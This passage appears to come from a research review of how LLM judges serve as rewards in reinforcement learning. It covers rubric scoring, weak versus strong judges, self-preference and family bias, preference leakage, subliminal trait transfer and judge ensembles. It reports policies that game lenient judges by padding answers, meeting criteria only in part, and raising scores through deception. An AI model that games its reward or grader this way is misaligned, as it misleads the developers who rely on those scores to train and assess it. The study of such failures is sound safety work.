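Each prompt in their data has its own rubric of weighted criteria. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last gets a reward of 0.7.

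The four main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same settings, two on medical questions and two on science questions. Within each subject, only the judge differed. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b, which was also the gold judge for Liu and colleagues. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training, also scored the policies' answers. The panel and the training judge were given the same prompts, answers and rubrics, so any gap between their scores had to come from the judges.

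Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared both judges with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained policy. The strong judge agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both subjects, and the weak judge on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of the weak judge's mistakes were criteria it wrongly marked as met. These made up 10% of all criteria in medicine and 20% in science, against about 5% for the strong judge.

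With the weak judge, the training score rose steeply while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected. Over the run, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Medical runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem wasn't limited to small policies.

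With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close. The panel rejected 15% to 21% of new credits in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, with no upward trend. Some of these rejections may be the panel's own errors. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on a separate set of answers, gpt-oss-120b matched the experts about as well as the panel members did.

The results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, show the same pattern. The policy trained on the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained on the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level. Each configuration had only one training run, so small differences in timing don't mean much.

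Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, if a criterion asks for advice to stop a drug and see a doctor, an answer might get full credit for mentioning only the doctor. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had implied but not stated, or had stated without the required reason or qualification. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and stayed about the same throughout training.

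Since the training score never showed when the weak judge's policies had peaked, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. If the two are close, the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric in its prompt. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The test takes little compute, but it needs a rubric for every prompt. It also measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it will be misleading if the rubric describes quality poorly.

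### What remains when the rubric is incomplete

The runs with the strong judge show how large that problem can be. For the medical run, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel judges to compare the trained policy's answers with those of the untrained one. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't.

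The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised the ratings for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered those for factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall rating fell by 1.02. The answers became 2.8 times as long, and they contained more false claims as they got longer.

The rubrics made this outcome likely. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 13,000 criteria and found that 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria that depend on the answer being true or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong or bloated. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while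 the share of other criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%.

A stronger judge reduced the damage but didn't remove it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, on a slightly different measurement from the one above. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

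These comparisons depend on what the prompt told the judges without a rubric to value. It listed conciseness as one of five qualities, told them to count false claims, and said that a long list with several errors should score below a short, accurate answer. A reader who wanted thorough coverage might have rated the trained policy higher. Still, the fall in factual correctness is hard to defend for medical advice. The result also limits what the HealthBench gains show, because about three quarters of the weight in that benchmark's rubrics likewise rewards answers for including particular content.

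Adding criteria about what to avoid can help, but only with faults the developer has already noticed. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a shopping assistant with rubrics written for each query. Its average helpfulness score rose from 55 to 70, but it also recommended duplicate products more often (13% against 3%) and made up more product identifiers (29% against 11%). With the same judge, adding five general criteria aimed at these faults to every query brought duplicates down to 1.6% and invented identifiers to 7.7%, and lowered helpfulness by less than a point.

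### Three judges that gave similar policies

*QUBRIC* also compares training judges, and there the choice made little difference. Zhang and colleagues at Amazon and Georgia Tech trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy to follow instructions with each of three judges, keeping the queries, rubrics and settings the same. The judges were Qwen3-235B, the much smaller Qwen3-32B, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also served as the evaluation judge.

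| Training judge | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

All three policies improved, and they finished within two points of each other on each benchmark. The policy trained with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge had no advantage, even though the same model did the final scoring. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a judge's general ability matters less than how reliably it applies a given rubric.

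The results may differ from Mahmoud and colleagues' partly because of how the criteria are written. Zhang and colleagues tried to put all the knowledge needed for grading into each criterion. A judge that knows no chemistry can check whether an answer says that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, but it needs to know the science to check whether an explanation is "scientifically accurate". Four judges agreed better with a reference judge on criteria that contained the needed knowledge than on those that didn't (an average Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.72 against 0.61), though there were only 59 criteria of the second kind. Zhang and colleagues also rewrote vague queries as specific scenarios and had the judge check each criterion separately, while Mahmoud and colleagues' judges checked a whole rubric at once.

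Clear criteria can't be the whole explanation, because many of the criteria GPT-4o-mini misjudged were specific too. It gave credit to responses that met only half of a two-part requirement, a mistake that takes care to avoid but no expertise. Zhang and colleagues' rules require each criterion to cover a single point. This prevents the most common type of mistake in the other study, at least when the rubric writer follows the rule.

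Training length also differed greatly between the studies. The runs with different judges in *QUBRIC* apparently used the standard 60 steps, about one pass over 8,000 queries. Mahmoud and colleagues trained for five passes over a larger set, and the medical policy trained with their weak judge kept improving on HealthBench until step 200. If they had stopped at step 60, they might also have concluded that the judge hardly mattered. Liu and colleagues' deceptive policies took far longer still to emerge.

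The judges in *QUBRIC* may also have been closer in quality. On 100 criteria with human labels, Qwen3-235B was right 83% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 81%, although Qwen erred by being too lenient and Claude by being too strict. Zhang and colleagues give no such figure for Qwen3-32B. A similar model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was the worst of the candidates that Mahmoud and colleagues considered, wrongly crediting more than 30% of all criteria in both subjects. If Qwen3-32B is similarly lenient on ordinary rubrics, the design of the rubrics did a great deal to make up for it.

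The evaluation may also have missed some reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues report benchmark results for the three judges but don't compare each training score with an independent one over time. Two of the three columns in the table come from Arena-Hard, the benchmark on which Liu and colleagues' policy scored so well through deception. Gains of two to five points don't resemble that case, but some of the improvement could come from padding.

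Neither study varied these factors one at a time. The most informative experiment would be to train for several hundred steps with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using *QUBRIC*'s queries and rubrics. If the policy still learned mainly what an independent panel rejects, judge quality would be the main factor. Until someone tries it, the safer conclusion is that well-written criteria make a cheaper judge adequate for a short run.

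The same uncertainty applies to gpt-oss-120b, which did well as a training judge for Mahmoud and colleagues but was easy to deceive in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Checking separate criteria may have protected the judge, since an answer that refuses the request contains few of the required facts. But Mahmoud and colleagues also used a small KL penalty and stopped at step 475, well before the other policies' scores began to rise sharply.

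### Choosing a judge before training

The best way to test candidate judges is to train a policy with each one, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this prohibitively expensive. Developers mostly rely instead on benchmarks that measure how often a judge picks the better of two answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which introduces one such benchmark, acknowledges that progress on these benchmarks has not led to equal progress in training.

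Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama model, each on a dataset with a different share of its labels flipped. Each reward model in turn served as the gold standard for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy therefore had some predictive value, but reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to policies of quite different quality. The test was also favourable to accuracy, because the ten models differed only in how many of their training labels were wrong, while judges from different developers differ in many other ways.

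Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, used 14 existing reward models and found that some benchmarks have almost no predictive value. They worked with maths problems, where the answer key gives a reliable gold score. For each reward model they ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 answers and fitted Gao and colleagues' formula, d(α − βd), to the proxy score and to the gold score. They then calculated

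γ = area between the two curves / area under the gold curve

A γ of 0 means the proxy score matched the gold score throughout, and larger values mean more overoptimisation. γ predicted how well policies did with both best-of-n and PPO. But measuring it took more than 500,000 model calls per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a benchmark that would predict γ with fewer. They tried 16 designs, with two policies. The table gives the share of the variation in γ (r²) that each of five designs explained.

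| Better answers | Worse answers | First policy | Second policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One, written by a person | One, from an early GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, reworded by GPT-4o | One, from an early GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One, reworded by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, reworded by GPT-4o | Three, from random models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

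The first row is the design of the maths part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. It predicts almost nothing because the better and worse answers differ in ways unrelated to correctness. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407. A reward model can do well on such pairs by preferring the shorter answer, but that preference doesn't help when all the answers come from one policy and look alike.

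Using several answers from different models also helped, but restyling one answer several times did not. The benchmark explained 92% of the variation for the first policy when the wrong answers came from three different models, and 21% when they were three restyled versions of one wrong answer. The strictest scoring rule, which counts a success only if every better answer beats every worse one, matched γ most closely.

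Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a benchmark only because it predicts γ best. One design explained close to 90% of the variation in γ but only 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 83% of the variation in PPO results. They interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law, since γ comes from one optimisation method and a benchmark fitted closely to it may not suit another. With only 14 reward models, though, the gap could also be due to chance. Their design also did better than existing benchmarks on code. On safety it ranked reward models fairly well, but r² was too low to be significant.

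### Agreement overall and agreement within a prompt

Researchers usually test judges that give scores, rather than pick a winner, by correlating their scores with reference scores over a whole dataset. A high correlation can come entirely from scoring answers to easy prompts higher than answers to hard ones. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt deserve 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard one deserve 0.3 and 0.2. A judge that scores them 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 has a correlation of 0.95 with the true scores, yet it scores the worse answer higher for both prompts.

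Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this in practice. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect judge would have given. It found the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

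Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Ties made it even harder to tell apart answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 could use any number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different ones, and it gave two such answers equal scores 67% of the time. The probability-weighted average that Liu and colleagues used as a reward is one way to break these ties.

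On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5's choices gave 61% of the possible improvement when it compared the two answers directly, up from 21% when it scored them separately. It declared a tie in only 4% of the direct comparisons. But when Landesberg limited the total amount of text the judge could process and had it choose among four answers, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer once.

Four of the five other judges that Landesberg tested on a smaller sample also gave less than half of the possible improvement. GPT-5.2 did much better, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and 69% of the possible improvement. Llama-3.3-70B did worst, with a correlation of 0.23 and 19% of the possible improvement. As a rough guide, a judge needs a within-prompt correlation of 0.4 to give half of the possible improvement when choosing among four answers.

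The choice of test answers can make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the model was no better at telling the good answers apart.

Landesberg studied only selection and trained no policies. The distinction between agreement within prompts and agreement across them should matter at least as much for GRPO, which subtracts the average score of each group of answers and so removes any information in the judge's scores about which prompts are easy. A test for a training judge should therefore use several answers to each prompt, preferably from the policy itself, and measure agreement within prompts.

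Even that test covers only the answers the policy writes before training. Measuring exposure, as Lyu and colleagues did, extends coverage to patterns someone already suspects. The best available check for other patterns is a trial run in which people read some of the answers. A short trial can miss the worst problems, since Liu and colleagues' policies trained for at least 700 steps before deception raised their scores.

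## Judges that favour their own or related models

A judge can overrate its own text or text by related models. Benchmarks that use such a judge rank those models too high, and training with it rewards a policy for resembling the judge. Early estimates of this bias were large, but better controls have since shown that most of judges' apparent preference for their own answers has other causes. Some of the preference remains, and a judge can also favour models trained on its outputs.

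### Recognition or familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from two datasets. Each model then saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and was asked separately which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. When two models judged the same pairs, their average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so at least one must have been biased.

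Panickssery and colleagues tested whether models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, and with 500 training articles both became more than 90% accurate. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relation was roughly linear. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same relation. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation can't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also told the judges who had written each summary, sometimes with the names swapped. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary carried their own name, but on the other the swap made no clear difference.

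Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed the simpler explanation that judges prefer familiar text. They measured familiarity by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token. Perplexity is low when the text is predictable to the model, as its own text usually is. On pairs of answers that people had compared on Chatbot Arena, most of the judges they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For four of the six judges, this preference was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. If familiarity is the cause, a judge doesn't need to recognise its own work to favour it, and it should also favour other models that write similarly.

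One study of eight LLM judges found that GPT-4 had the largest self-preference. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The study used the difference between these rates, 0.52, as its measure of GPT-4's bias. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4.

That measure may count merit as bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so its answers were usually better. The other 278 pairs probably include many close calls and some careless votes, and an unbiased judge might have preferred GPT-4's answer in a good number of them. To separate bias from merit, researchers need either answers they can check or a comparison with how the same judge treats other models.

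### How much of the preference is earned

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, for which they could check every answer. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. On pairs where exactly one answer was right, they calculated two shares:

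earned share = own answer chosen and right / own answer chosen

harmful share = own answer chosen but wrong / own answer wrong

Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. They also chose their own answers more often, mostly with good reason. On maths, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices of its own answer were justified. But when it was wrong and its opponent was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time.

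The two figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong when a weaker one is right. Suppose the judge's answer is right in 95 of 100 such pairs, and the judge chooses its own answer in all 95 of those and in 4 of the other 5. The earned share is then 95 / 99, or 96%, and the harmful share is 4 / 5, or 80%. Such a judge is accurate on average but gives almost no help with the problems it can't solve.

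Even the harmful share may not show favouritism. A model that gets a problem wrong often can't tell which answer is right, and might choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They then calculated

excess = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer)

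with the same better answer as the alternative both times. If the judge is merely confused, the excess should be about zero. They reran four earlier studies in this way, including those of Panickssery and Chen, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. For tasks without an answer key, other language models decided which answer was better.

| Judge | Task | Own worse answer chosen | Excess over other models' worse answers |
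| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Multiple-choice questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | Multiple-choice questions | 43.2% | 0.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

(The 54.1% for Qwen2.5-72B on maths is an average probability, whereas Chen and colleagues' 86% counts verdicts, so the two aren't directly comparable.)

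Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and half of the experiments were no longer statistically significant. The oldest evidence, from the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, was the weakest. There, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones.

The 10.4% figure is a poor guide to any particular judge. On maths, the average reduction was 99%, but only because seven judges with an excess below zero offset those that kept a real bias. On the multiple-choice questions, seven of the 11 judges still had a significant excess. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the excess rose steadily with size, from 3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19 for the largest. Developers tend to choose large models as judges, so the remaining bias is concentrated in the models they are most likely to use. Some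 of these estimates rest on few cases, though. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, gave an inferior answer to only 20 of the maths problems.

The two studies also disagree about whether reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they first reasoned step by step, and that models trained for long reasoning chose theirs even less often. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and the Qwen judges' excess seemed to increase. Reasoning may therefore help a judge find the right answer without making it more impartial between two wrong ones.

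### Bias towards a whole family

Roytburg and colleagues' control can miss a judge's preference for related models. If some of the replacement answers come from the judge's own model family, the subtraction removes from the result any favouritism the judge shows to the whole family.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimated both kinds of bias together. Nine models from four families answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models scored all the answers for qualities such as completeness, correctness and conciseness. Three trained people also scored each answer. The researchers then fitted a regression:

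judge's score = judge's usual level + b × human score + self-bias (if the answer is its own) + family bias (if a relative wrote it) + error

The first term accounts for how lenient or strict a judge is, and b accounts for how closely its scores follow the human scores. A further term, omitted here, accounts for differences between the qualities. The remainder is how much higher a judge scores its own answers, or those of related models, than other answers with the same human score.

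GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated itself, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also overrated other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The biases were small, but so were the differences between models. Average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was 0.02, about the size of the self-bias. A GPT or Claude judge could therefore determine which of the two scored higher.

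Noise in the human scores may have inflated these estimates, because it makes the regression correct too little for quality, and a strong model's better answers can then look like self-bias. The three human raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement was only modest after correcting for chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28 on average, where 1 is perfect). Noise doesn't easily explain the family bias, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet also overrated the weaker Claude models. The results changed little when the researchers controlled for length or replaced the human scores with scores from other families' models.

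Family bias doesn't appear in every judge, and newer models may differ from those of 2024. *RealCADBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-aided design, used Kimi K2.6 as the judge. It ranked GPT-5.5 first of six systems in both runs, and its relative Kimi K3 third in one run and second in the other. Without a separate measure of quality, this result rules out only a bias large enough to put Kimi K3 first.

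### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model from another developer if that model was trained on text the judge generated. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. It matters because many developers fine-tune small models on answers written by a leading model, then use the leading model to grade the fine-tuned ones.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers, then had the teachers judge the students against each other. Write WR(i, j) for the share of comparisons that teacher i's student wins when teacher j is the judge. The inflation for student i is

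(WR(i, i) − A) / A, where A = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2

and the preference leakage score is the average of this figure for the two students. For example, if each student wins 60% of comparisons with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other teacher, A is 50% and the score is 20%. Both judges see the same answers, so the score doesn't depend on which student is really better.

For students based on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% when the teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini. If each student won half its comparisons on average, it would win about 62% with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other student's teacher. The score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Students based on the larger Qwen-2.5-14B showed a similar pattern. A score near zero shows only that the two judges don't disagree in favour of their own students, not that they are fair, because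 two judges that prefer the same style would also score zero.

Li and colleagues varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data to see how this changed the effect.

| Relation between judge and data writer | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers, same instructions | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
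| Data writer trained on the judge's answers, new instructions | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers generated the training data for a new Mistral student. The new student was never trained on the judge's own text, yet the score fell very little. A developer who knows only the direct source of a model's training data could easily miss such a connection.

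In the fourth row, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the last row, the judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. These are more distantly related to the teachers, but they are also weaker judges, and a judge that chooses more randomly can't show as much bias. The drop from 8.9% to 2.8% may be only partly due to the more distant relationship. All five rows also come from one pair of teachers and one small student model.

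The judges don't seem to recognise their students. When asked whether one of their students had written an answer, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing. A small trained classifier could tell the three students apart with 82% accuracy, so the answers contained traces of their teachers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on maths questions and larger on writing. These results fit Wataoka and colleagues' explanation better than they fit recognition, since the judges favour a familiar style without identifying its source.

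Removing the bias in practice is harder. On pairs that people had labelled, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4's errors favoured its students more often than their opponents, by 17.8 points. Paraphrasing the answers did not reduce this gap, and having GPT-4 reason before judging reduced it only to 15.6. Adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set worked best, reducing it to 7.3.

Gains measured by a related judge can be real even when there is leakage. *ARBOR* (2026) describes a way to train search agents with rewards from a Qwen model. Nearly all the gains remained when a judge from another family rescored the answers.

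### What a judge's scores alone can carry

In most of these experiments, the student copied text the teacher had written. When Li and colleagues instead had the teachers only pick the better of two answers and trained the students on those choices with DPO, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. Scores contain much less information than text, but they can still pass on some of the judge's traits.

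Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested how little information a judge must give a student model to pass on a preference. The title refers to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from data that contain no visible sign of it. Earlier experiments trained students on a teacher's text, such as lists of numbers, whereas this student received only scores for its own outputs.

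The students were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. The judge was a copy of the student, given a preference for one animal, such as elephants, through a system prompt or fine-tuning. The student wrote lists of invented words or of numbers, under rules that excluded the animals' names. The judge scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to the text. The students trained on these scores using GRPO for 80 steps, with a group size of eight and a KL penalty.

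Each run had a twin with the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal, such as tigers. Let B be the log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger" in the student's answers to questions about its favourite animal. The measure of transfer is

S = ½ × (change in B with the elephant judge − change in B with the tiger judge)

Subtracting the twin removes the effects of training that don't depend on the judge's animal, such as learning the list format. Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two in which the untrained student wrote too few valid lists. They found reliable transfer in 17 of the remaining 46, always towards the judge's animal. Six of those 17 used only numbers.

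The effect was small. Across the 17 combinations, the odds of one animal's name over the other differed between the twins by about 2% to 18%. The name in the student's sampled answers changed in only two combinations, which could be due to chance given the number of tests.

A list of numbers can carry a preference for elephants because the preference changes which lists the judge rates as probable. Each judge gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with its animal's name, and each animal also shifted the size of the numbers the judge preferred. GRPO then changes the student's weights to make the favoured lists more probable. If this change also happens to make the word "elephant" more probable, the preference transfers. To confirm the cause, Kim and Choi gave both twins the average of the two judges' scores in two of the combinations. The students changed as much as before,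 but the preference no longer transferred.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 combinations with a judge from the other model family, and the average effect across them was clearly smaller than with the student's own model. They also detected none in the eight combinations they tried with 8-billion-parameter judges, even when judge and student belonged to the same family. These judges' scores still reflected their animal, but the judges favoured different lists, and making those lists more probable did not reliably shift the student's preference. The judge apparently has to be nearly the same model as the student for transfer to occur, though these tests could have missed a small effect.

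The same method also transmitted less benign traits. Kim and Choi gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers and tested 12 combinations. At the end of training, six showed reliable transfer, four towards the judge's trait and two away from it. The choices implied by the students' answer probabilities moved by at most about one percentage point.

The experiment differs greatly from ordinary training with an LLM judge. Its scores were log-probabilities, which are a much finer signal than grades from 1 to 10, and the researchers had deliberately given the judges a strong preference. Transfer may not require such fine scores, since it still occurred in two combinations when Kim and Choi replaced them with rankings. But those rankings still came from log-probabilities, and nobody has shown the effect with a judge that grades useful answers against a rubric.

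### When the policy is its own judge

When a policy grades its own answers, the judge and the policy are as closely related as possible, but some of the biases above matter less than one might expect. If the judge adds half a point to everything the policy writes, GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. Uniform self-preference like this distorts comparisons between models, but not comparisons between several answers from one model.

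A judge's preference for familiar text doesn't cancel out when it compares answers from the same policy, because some are more typical of that policy than others. Rewarding the typical answers makes them more common and the policy's output less varied. In an extreme case, Kim and Choi found that same-model judges' scores were almost perfectly correlated with the student's own log-probabilities, so training made rare outputs rarer. However, their reward was itself a log-probability, and a judge that follows a rubric should favour typical answers less strongly.

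Shared mistakes are probably a larger risk than favouritism. Lyu and colleagues calculate exposure by multiplying how often a policy writes a pattern by how often the judge accepts it. With an unrelated judge, there is no particular reason for both rates to be high for the same patterns. When the policy judges its own answers, a misconception that often leads it to write a wrong answer may also lead it to accept that answer. Roytburg and colleagues' correction shows that judges often choose wrong answers out of confusion rather than favouritism, but the policy gets the same reward for the wrong answer in either case.

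The closest evidence comes from judges related to the policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths with a reference-free judge built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% reached with the answer key as reward, and they saw no sign of reward hacking in 100 steps. When they trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge became overconfident and gave answers an average 28% probability of being right, when only 17% were. In the *QUBRIC* comparison from the previous section, a Qwen policy did about as well with two Qwen judges as with Claude. Both results suggest that a related judge can work well in short runs, at least if it is much larger than the policy or has clear criteria, but neither tests a policy that judges itself.

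The clearest case of self-judging among recent open models is DeepSeek-V4, which grades its own answers to tasks that are hard to verify. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to judge as well as to answer (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The developers call the scores highly robust and say the method needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations, but they give no figures alongside these claims. This training produces specialist models for different domains, and distillation then replaces the previous version's mixed reinforcement learning stage. If a specialist has learned to write answers that it wrongly scores highly, distillation could pass the habit on.

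Kimi K2 also critiques its own answers, but Agnihotri and Kapoor don't say whether the judge for Kimi K3 is the policy itself. They note that none of the three models' reports states whether the judge's scores are calibrated, meaning whether answers scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time.

Smaller projects usually combine self-judging with an outside reward. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a copy of the policy compares lines of reasoning about audio clips, and a check of the final answer carries equal weight. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the policy writes its own rubric before answering. If it were rewarded only for meeting that rubric, it could write a few trivial criteria, so the method also rewards answers that meet a separate reference rubric. The policy can't change these outside checks, but they are hardest to find for essays, advice and other open-ended answers, the same tasks for which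 developers turn to self-judging.

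## Errors that judges from different families share

Judges from different model families often accept the same bad answers, and training can make such answers more common. If a judge may favour the policy, a developer can switch to a judge from another company or combine several. This reduces self-preference, but it prevents overoptimisation only if a new judge rejects the bad answers that the old one accepts.

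### Ensembles of reward models

Early work combined reward models rather than LLM judges. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models. In some runs they also flipped a quarter of the training labels, to imitate disagreement between human labellers. Each ensemble had five reward models, which started from the same pretrained model, learned from the same comparisons and differed only in random seed. Coste and colleagues tried the average of the five scores, the lowest score, and a version that penalises disagreement:

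combined score = mean of the scores − λ · variance of the scores

Best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers showed no overoptimisation when the ensemble used its lowest score or a variance penalty. With noisy labels, ensembles reached a final gold score up to about 75% higher than single reward models, though averaging the scores still led to some overoptimisation. With PPO, using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced the decline in gold score, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the gold score considerably.

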